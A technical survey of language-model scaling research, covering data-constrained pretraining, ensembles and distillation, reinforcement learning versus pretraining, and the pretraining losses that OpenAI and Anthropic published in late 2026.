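| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, published coefficients | Loss, refit |
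|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Infinite | 1.4 trillion | 1.853 | 1.892 |
| 70 billion | Infinite | 1.773 | 1.899 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 1.690 | 1.817 |

Under both sets of coefficients, the first tenfold increase in size achieves more than half the reduction in loss that infinite size would. Both also give a lower loss for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its text than for an infinitely large model with Chinchilla's text, although under the refit the difference is well within the error of the estimates. For an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the published coefficients give a loss of 1.94, the same as for Chinchilla. The refit gives 1.95, slightly lower than the 1.97 it gives for Chinchilla.

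The exact figures are doubtful because the formula works badly for models trained on very little text per parameter, and an infinitely large model is the extreme case. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far above the curve, up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets. The cause is unknown. If those runs are typical of models with so little text per parameter, the formula overstates the benefit of size.

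The formula also adds the effects of size and text as if they were independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) compared it with two large sets of runs and found errors of several per cent where size and text were most out of balance. In their data, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their replacement formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E. As N goes to infinity, the predicted loss approaches (B/D^β)^k + E, so there is still a floor that depends on the amount of text.

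Extrapolation adds further uncertainty. For four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for coefficients that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the equally good fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

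An infinitely large model is further out than that. The formula also assumes that extra parameters can't make up for missing text, which guarantees a floor, so the calculation can't prove that the floor exists. Experiments that enlarge the model while holding the text fixed provide better evidence.

### More passes over the same text

The calculation assumes that the model is trained on each token once. A developer who has run out of new text can train on the same text again, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Gains continued up to about 16 epochs and then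 faded quickly. According to the formula they fitted, repeating a dataset indefinitely lowers the loss no more than training once on about 16 times as much fresh text.

The same formula also discounts parameters beyond the model size that makes the best use of a single pass through a given amount of text. Each extra parameter counts for less than the one before, and even an infinite number would be equivalent to only a finite number of useful ones. The fit suggests that surplus parameters lose value faster than repeated text does.

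Surplus parameters can still be useful. With 100 million tokens of text, the best model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and roughly 20 to 60 passes over the text. This took about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half. So a developer who is short of text has good reason to use a model much larger than Chinchilla's rule suggests, as long as the model is also trained on the text many times.

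If the developer increases both far enough, the loss starts to rise again because the model has begun to overfit. It memorises its training text, including accidental details that don't help with other text. Chai and Xiong estimated where overfitting begins. Their fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion tokens. Beyond those points, within the range they studied, every way of using more compute made the model worse. Larger models overfitted sooner. In a separate set of runs on one fixed dataset, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

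Here a bigger model with the same training ends up with a higher loss, which directly contradicts the size claim. But Chai and Xiong deliberately used one recipe throughout, and the point where a model starts to overfit depends heavily on the recipe.

### Three small models against an infinite one

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go if text were scarce but compute were unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Under the usual recipe, with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

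The first change was to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter then stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it there, which makes it harder for the model to memorise one-off details. Developers commonly set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times as high. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned for each size, larger models were better again. Their losses followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives another estimate of the loss an infinitely large model would reach with fixed text, 3.43. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was within about 0.04 of it.

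The team then built ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. They trained each model separately on the same text, with a different random starting point and document order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimate for a single infinitely large model. A possible reason, from earlier theoretical work that Kim and colleagues cite, is that a network tends to learn only one of several features that would each help with a prediction. Networks that start differently learn different features, so the ensemble covers more of them.

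An ensemble is slow to run because every member has to process every token. The team therefore distilled an ensemble of eight into a single model with 300 million parameters, which they trained on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by the ensemble. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

| Recipe, with the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size | 3.75 |
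| Strong weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Strong weight decay, infinite size (estimate) | 3.43 |
| 300 million parameters, distilled from an ensemble of eight | 3.36 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters (estimate) | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many models of infinite size (estimate) | 3.17 |

A model with 300 million parameters and the right training thus did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size under the simpler recipe. Even with a single model of that size as its teacher, a new model of the same design about matched the limit. The estimate for infinite size is weakly supported because it comes from fitting a curve with three free coefficients to four models, although repeating the work with other random seeds moved it by at most 0.02.

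Ensembles of larger models still reached a lower loss than ensembles of smaller ones, which is why the last row of the table is lower than the one above it. Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the full combination needs 5.17 times less text than the usual recipe to reach the same loss. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less.

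Later experiments support the main result. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. With an earlier recipe's fixed settings, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations and then rose as they added compute. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and allowed ensembles, the loss kept falling and went below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations. In their recommended plan, model size and the number of epochs grow quickly at first and then level off, and most further compute goes to adding models to the ensemble.

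Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task in which the model predicts text from copies with some words hidden. They estimate that, when training already uses strong weight decay, adding this task helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The benefit grew with model size, from a loss reduction of 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, which makes sense if larger models have more capacity to waste on memorising.

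The best recipe depends on how much text is available. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay raised the loss at every budget when models were trained on their text only once. When the text was repeated, it raised the loss at small budgets but lowered it at large ones. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, also affects how low the loss can go. The best settings can require so many sequential updates that a developer with a deadline couldn't use them.

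All of these datasets are tiny. The largest in Kim and colleagues' scaling experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about 900 times fewer than Chinchilla's. Their curves suggest that the saving in text would stay about the same with larger datasets, but they base this on four dataset sizes and describe the fits as noisy. Developers with trillions of tokens have also had less need to repeat them, so they are further from the point where a larger model overfits. A later section covers how soon text will become scarce for them. At the scales tested so far, though, the floor on the loss clearly depends on both the text and the recipe, and changing the recipe can lower the loss more than adding parameters can.

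### When extra parameters do nothing

Every curve so far comes from a setup in which large networks train properly, which for a long time they often didn't. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with 20 and 56 layers, and the deeper one made more errors even on the training images. It had enough parameters to do whatever the smaller one did, but training failed to find the right values. They fixed this by having each block of layers add its output to its input instead of replacing it, so that information and corrections could pass through all the layers. Transformers use the same method. This fix changed the architecture, but several other things also have to be right before a larger network performs better.

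One optimiser, plain gradient descent, applies the same learning rate to every parameter and trains large transformers poorly. Most developers adopted Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to that parameter's recent gradients. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were noticeably worse when the learning rate was scheduled to decline over a run more than 25% longer than the actual one.

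The best settings also change with size. In Baron and colleagues' fits, the best weight decay grows as N^0.398 when the text and the number of epochs stay the same, so a model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times as much. Someone who enlarges a model but keeps the same settings may conclude that size has stopped helping when only the settings are wrong. This complicates any test of the size claim, which is about adding parameters "with everything else unchanged". If weight decay is also left unchanged, the larger model may well be worse, but hardly anyone who believes the claim would accept that result.

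The mathematics of infinitely wide networks gives an extreme example. Under one common way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates, a network's features barely change during training as its width goes to infinity, so it can only learn how to combine the features it started with. Under a different scaling, it keeps learning new features. An infinitely wide network may therefore be a very good learner or a rather limited one, depending on settings other than the number of parameters.

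Large runs also need infrastructure that small ones don't. Thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, rounding errors can build up until training collapses, and some bugs appear only at scale. For example, if a bug leaks information about the next token into the input, a small model may be unable to use it. A larger model may learn to predict the token from the leak, and it will then have a very low loss but write poorly.

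Finally, a larger network helps only if the text contains more to learn. If trained on random strings, it would soon reach the lowest possible loss and stop improving. Web text is good training data partly because it has patterns at every level of difficulty, from spelling to scientific argument, and even the rarer ones recur often enough for a model to learn.

### Does lower loss mean better performance?

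Almost all these experiments measure success by loss. The best early evidence that this is reasonable came from Mengzhou Xia and colleagues in 2022. They compared Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, at different points in training. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity, which is calculated from loss, predicted performance well regardless of size. A large model did about as well as a small one with the same perplexity. This suggests that extra parameters help by lowering the loss, and that if the text and recipe limit how low the loss can go, they also limit performance on such tasks.

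Kim and colleagues tested whether lower loss still goes with better task performance when the recipe changes. They chose their recipes by loss alone and ran the task benchmarks only at the end of the project. The models with lower loss also made fewer errors on average across three tests of school science and everyday physics, and the best ensemble beat the best model from the usual recipe by about 9%. So the lower losses weren't just an artefact of how the team tuned its models.

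They also measured accuracy after continuing the pretraining of a finished 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens and then combined, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the dataset's original recipe averaged 39.2%. Much of the improvement came from simple changes to the training settings. A single copy trained on the 4 billion tokens scored 30.6% with the original settings and 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated passes.

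Loss is a much weaker predictor of performance on a single task. When Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of their largest model by 0.03, its score rose by 10.2 points on a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages and by 2.2 points on a science test. It didn't improve at all on two of their eight measures. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large, varied collection of text, including the mathematics problems, but scored lower on college mathematics. Some of this is noise, since a test may have only a few hundred questions. But loss is an average over many tokens, so it can also fall while a particular skill stays the same or gets worse.

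The answer also depends on which text the loss is measured on. A model can lower its average loss on web pages by getting better at predicting adverts, forum slang or the names of minor celebrities. None of this will help it prove a theorem, so loss on ordinary web text can be a poor guide to what the model can do. Training data with more examples of the wanted skill can help as much as a large increase in size. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into scarce English text could double the effective amount of training data, even when they tested only language tasks.

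The tests in these studies are also easy. Models with a billion parameters and a few hundred million tokens of training would score little better than chance on hard ones, so researchers choose questions on which such models get different scores. Better scores on school science are good evidence that lower loss reflects real learning, but they don't show how far the loss would have to fall before a model could do original research.

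## Experiments that trade pretraining against reinforcement learning

None of those experiments included reinforcement learning (RL). If RL builds new abilities instead of only drawing out existing ones, a modest base model with enough RL might overtake a much larger one. Researchers have tried to test this by applying RL to models whose starting ability they know and, in a few cases, by putting small models through both pretraining and RL and varying each.

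### How a model learns from its own attempts

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. The model generates four attempts, which differ because tokens are sampled partly at random. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average score. Here one attempt is right, so the average is 0.25.

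| Attempt | Answer | Score | Score minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 33 and 20 | 53 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Adds them and subtracts 6 | 47 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Adds them and subtracts 5 | 48 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Lists the numbers and miscounts | 45 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training program then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the second attempt more probable and every token of the others less probable, in proportion to the last column. It does the same for thousands of other problems. Researchers call this method GRPO, and most of the studies below use it or a close variant. The program checks only the final answer, so training reinforces a pointless remark in a successful attempt along with the step that mattered, and one score gives little information about a long attempt.

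If all four attempts fail, the average is zero, every entry in the last two columns is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing if all four succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that some attempts succeed and others fail is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 68% when p is 25%, 4% when p is 1%, and 0.04% when p is one in 10,000. With 16 attempts instead of four, the chance when p is 1% rises to 15%. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute available for sampling and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. But no practical number of attempts helps with a problem that the model essentially never solves. The developer then has to start with easier problems, reward partial progress or improve the model some other way first.

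### Does RL add abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72).

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compares base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem. When models had tens or hundreds of attempts and needed only one correct answer, the base models overtook the RL versions on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model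 led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some training after pretraining. In the paper's own RL run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

RL can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first problem 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 25.5% to 47.5%, but its average pass@128 has fallen from 86% to 50%.

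A model given many attempts may get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 questions, and the RL version for 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a series of tests. The base model also gave a high probability to the RL version's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but the team checked this on only two problems.

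Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia came to the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, published a month later. They reported that their model found solution strategies its base model lacked. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the Nvidia team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour), using several techniques to keep training stable and the model's answers varied.

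The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and with enough attempts they can solve many of the problems Yue and colleagues used, so RL had little room to widen the range of problems they could solve. *ProRL* included artificial reasoning tasks on which its base model did badly, and it also trained for a long time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first concentrates on solutions the model already tends to produce, which can narrow its range, and only later explores enough to widen it. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

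Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same short run of RL narrowed the range of problems a model could solve on one test and widened it on another. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics for 200 updates. On problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. So RL can widen the range without a long run, and the base model's initial success rate seems to matter more than the length of the run. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data also reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

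Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the model used before and after RL, with 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search. These methods may not be new to the model, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow pass@k just by changing how often a model uses methods it already has.

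Four researchers who worked on *ProRL* later co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Across the models and benchmarks they examined, more questions went from having at least one verified solution before RL to having none afterwards than the reverse.

The dispute is also partly about what it means to say a model can do something. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only practical numbers of attempts. If RL raised a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two, few people would say the model could already solve it. Better reliability on small steps can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. By LeCun's formula, cutting the error rate per step from 20% to 1% raises the chance of completing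 20 steps without error from about 1% to 82%.

Even in Yue and colleagues' interpretation, RL leaves much of the base model's ability unused. They tried six RL algorithms, and the trained model's pass@1 always stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

### Experiments that control what the base model has seen

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a developer's base model was trained on, so they can't be sure whether RL taught it something new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL on problems of varying difficulty, and counted a test answer as correct only if every step was right.

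On problems of the kind seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. The base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved ones with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14-operation problems raised pass@128 on both groups, by as much as 42 points. RL on problems that were too easy or far too hard didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence", and they think it reconciles Yue and colleagues' results with those of *ProRL*.

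A second experiment changed the pretraining data and kept the model size and the RL the same. The models saw problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and only the simplest ones in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL couldn't teach the models to solve harder problems in that setting. At 1%, RL succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations.

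The team also split a fixed amount of compute between RL and "mid-training", which is further next-token prediction on a narrower set of problems, in this case those with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that difficulty. Spending 80% was better for harder problems, where combining the two methods beat RL alone by 10.8 points. A model seems to need some mid-training before RL works well, and more RL as the tasks become less like those it was trained on.

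Other controlled studies disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes chains of algebra exercises in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had first copied worked examples of two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it had seen no chained examples, RL on the longer chains did not help, even though the model could do each part. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but failed in almost all cases on problems that required both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy.

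*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found more transfer. The task was to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models could handle longer lists than those in training and write expressions with structures that were absent from training. They learned balanced expressions such as (7 + 5) × (3 + 2) before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with right-nested ones such as 2 × (3 + (5 × 7)). These results are compatible with *Select and Improve* if any expression with several operations already gives the model some practice at combining steps. RL may extend an existing way of combining skills much more easily than it can start a new one.

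### Where the gains from RL level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance changes with RL compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the share of attempts that succeed on similar unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team's best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 for a model with 8 billion parameters. With that ceiling and illustrative values of 0.20 for R₀, 2 for B and 2,000 GPU-hours for C_mid, the success rate would be 0.41 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 4,000, 0.59 after 8,000 and 0.60 after 16,000.

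Some training choices raised the ceiling, including larger batches, longer chains of thought (up to about 32,000 tokens), and the loss function, which determines how strongly the model learns from attempts that a slightly older version of it wrote. The most striking was using more precise numbers in the last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding had caused the program that generates attempts and the one that updates the model to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Someone who saw performance level off near 0.52 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had reached its limit.

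Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how the program averages the loss over attempts, how it rescales the scores, and whether the chips that generate attempts have to wait for the chips that update the model. The division isn't strict, because once the team had combined its best choices, undoing any one barely moved the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, even when that choice had made a large difference to a weaker recipe. Small early experiments could also mislead, because small batches looked better at first but levelled off lower.

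The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But a short run may not show whether there is a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. The two fitted the first 200 updates of their runs almost equally well. When the runs continued to 350 updates, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one with added programming problems levelled off.

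Khatri and colleagues also tried their recipe on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters, about 17 billion, on each token. Its performance ceiling was much higher, and it outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. This is good evidence that a better base model makes RL more productive, but weaker evidence about the effect of size, since the models also differ in architecture. The comparison doesn't include pretraining compute.

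### One law for pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They used chess, where a small model can become reasonably good and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in records of human games. They then trained the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. During reinforcement learning, the models solved chess puzzles and scored 1 only if they found every move of the solution.

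The team ran RL on 36 models, which came in four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters and had seen different amounts of pretraining data. They measured pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty and fitted

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in operations. When C_RL is 10²⁰, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the predicted score at that amount of RL. The fitted version is

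f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

A model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 would solve 24% of the puzzles after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and one with a loss of 0.45 would solve 43%. Lower pretraining loss therefore still improved scores after RL. It was also a better predictor of scores after a lot of RL than after a little.

The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute:

g(N, D) = a + b × log₁₀ D + c × log₁₀ N

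The team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. The values of b were between 0.016 and 0.019, and those of c between 0.004 and 0.014. With each tenfold increase in RL, a model gained nearly 2 points more if it had seen ten times as much text, and about 1 point more if it had ten times the parameters. Larger size and more text also help by lowering L.

To find the best split of a budget between pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues combined this law with a Chinchilla-style formula that predicts L from N and D. They counted the usual 6 operations per parameter for each pretraining token and 10 for each RL token: 2 to generate it, 2 to compare the model with a reference copy and 6 to update the parameters. They calculated the score for hundreds of ways to divide each budget. The best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became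 the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. The best balance between parameters and pretraining tokens stayed close to what the Chinchilla-style formula gives without RL. Scores changed little near the best split, so the rise in RL's share is more reliable than the exact percentages.

In the measured results, the best runs also spent a larger share of compute on RL as budgets grew. For the model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%. At small budgets, the model was so weak that extra RL couldn't make up for less pretraining. At larger budgets, more pretraining lowered the loss only slightly, so RL became the better use of compute.

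The law can't support extrapolation to frontier models. If RL's share kept rising by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size, it would be about 50% for a model with a trillion parameters. But the law assumes that RL gains continue in a straight line, which would eventually take the success rate past 100%. Khatri and colleagues' curves level off, so following the law would at some point mean doing RL that no longer achieved much. The law is also less accurate at the edge of the data. When the team predicted the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 when they left out a smaller size.

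The largest budget in the calculation was also only 10²¹ operations, about a three-hundredth of what GPT-3's training took in 2020. Chess differs from language too. It has exact answers, a vocabulary of 81 tokens and no need for knowledge of the world, and in the team's fits extra text lowered the loss much faster than it does for ordinary language. Shen and colleagues say the numbers aren't predictions for language models. In practice, the amount of compute used for RL relative to pretraining has varied widely. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

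The team did check the general pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text and then trained with RL on mathematics problems. They started RL from 14 points in pretraining, after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those pretrained on more text improved faster. All 14 versions had the same number of parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of size.

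Shen and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute about new abilities. RL raised pass@1 in every run, but for the larger models pass@16 barely changed or fell, and more pretraining often raised it more effectively. To see why, the team compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. After RL, the models' written reasoning covered more alternatives but did not extend further ahead.

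### Training a small model on a larger one's answers

Developers can also improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. DeepSeek compared this with RL in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first widely used reasoning model. It applied large-scale RL to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and trained another model of the same size on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had itself been through RL. The distilled model did significantly better on every benchmark.

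The 32-billion-parameter model was large enough to perform at least as well as the distilled model, but its own RL run didn't get it to that level. The comparison doesn't show that distillation takes less compute overall, because pretraining the teacher and then training it further also took compute. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by RL alone need enormous compute and may still perform worse than distilled ones. It also said that going beyond human intelligence may require both stronger base models and more RL, since distillation needs a teacher that is already better than the student.

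Yue and colleagues found that distillation can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts they allowed, whereas the version trained with RL eventually fell behind the base model as the number of attempts grew. This fits with RL reinforcing only what the model has already tried, while distillation lets it copy solutions it would never have found by itself.

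Training a model to copy a larger one can also make it worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Outside mathematics, the smaller Qwen model got better at some tasks and worse at many, while Gemma got worse at everything they tested. They suggest that Gemma declined more because its style of reasoning differed more from the larger model's.

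### Substitutes or complements?

Model size and RL can substitute for each other when the goal is a particular benchmark score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *ProRL* rivalled larger models on some benchmarks after long RL training. A company that wants a cheap model for school mathematics may therefore do better with more RL than with more parameters.

Most of the evidence, though, suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) are complements. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned more efficiently from RL, though each further increase in size helped less as efficiency approached a limit. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, larger models improved slightly faster.

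The answer also changes with the difficulty of the test. On the easiest chess puzzles, the two largest models soon solved nearly everything, so further RL gained them little and size looked like a substitute for it. On the medium puzzles, the larger models had more room to improve and gained more from each increase in RL. Tasks beyond today's models should be more like the medium puzzles, as long as the model succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce its successes.

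But RL needs a capable starting model from pretraining, and size is only one way to get one. Shen and colleagues estimated RL ceilings for ten models that each had 20 million parameters but were pretrained on different amounts of text. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%.

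## What the loss and capability figures of frontier models show

Frontier models are far larger than Shen and colleagues' chess models. Until late 2026, outsiders couldn't check whether the same pattern held for them, because developers kept their pretraining losses secret. On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published Anthropic's. Kaplan compared both companies' losses with a score for what each model could do after all its training.

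Pachocki treats falling loss as the main source of new abilities. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points to large capability gains that came with almost no change in loss. Neither company has disclosed how many parameters these models have, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the effect of size.

### How the companies measured loss

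OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot held out of training. The code isn't on the public web, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Code is easier to predict than prose, so the loss on it tends to be lower. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, equivalent to a perplexity of about 2.1.

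GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a loss of 0.904, which is 0.143 higher than that of GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference is an average per token, so it adds up to 14.3 over a typical passage of 100 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore assigns the actual text a probability about 1.6 million times as high as GPT-4o does.

Anthropic's losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an unreleased model. They are much lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Claude predicts text better. Kaplan warns that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If a token averages four characters, for example, a loss of 0.76 per token equals 0.19 per character. The choice of text matters too, since routine code is much easier to predict than a novel.

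One other company has a loss figure that is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use. Microsoft also splits text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI. In the announcement, which TheZvi quotes, Suleyman puts the model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss largely determines what a model can become, the two should be about equally capable after equally good later training. The 0.819 describes only the base model, so it can't show whether they would be.

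### How Anthropic scores capability

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and estimates them all together from the available results. Two models can therefore get comparable scores without taking exactly the same tests. In a simple version, a model's expected result on a benchmark is

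1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

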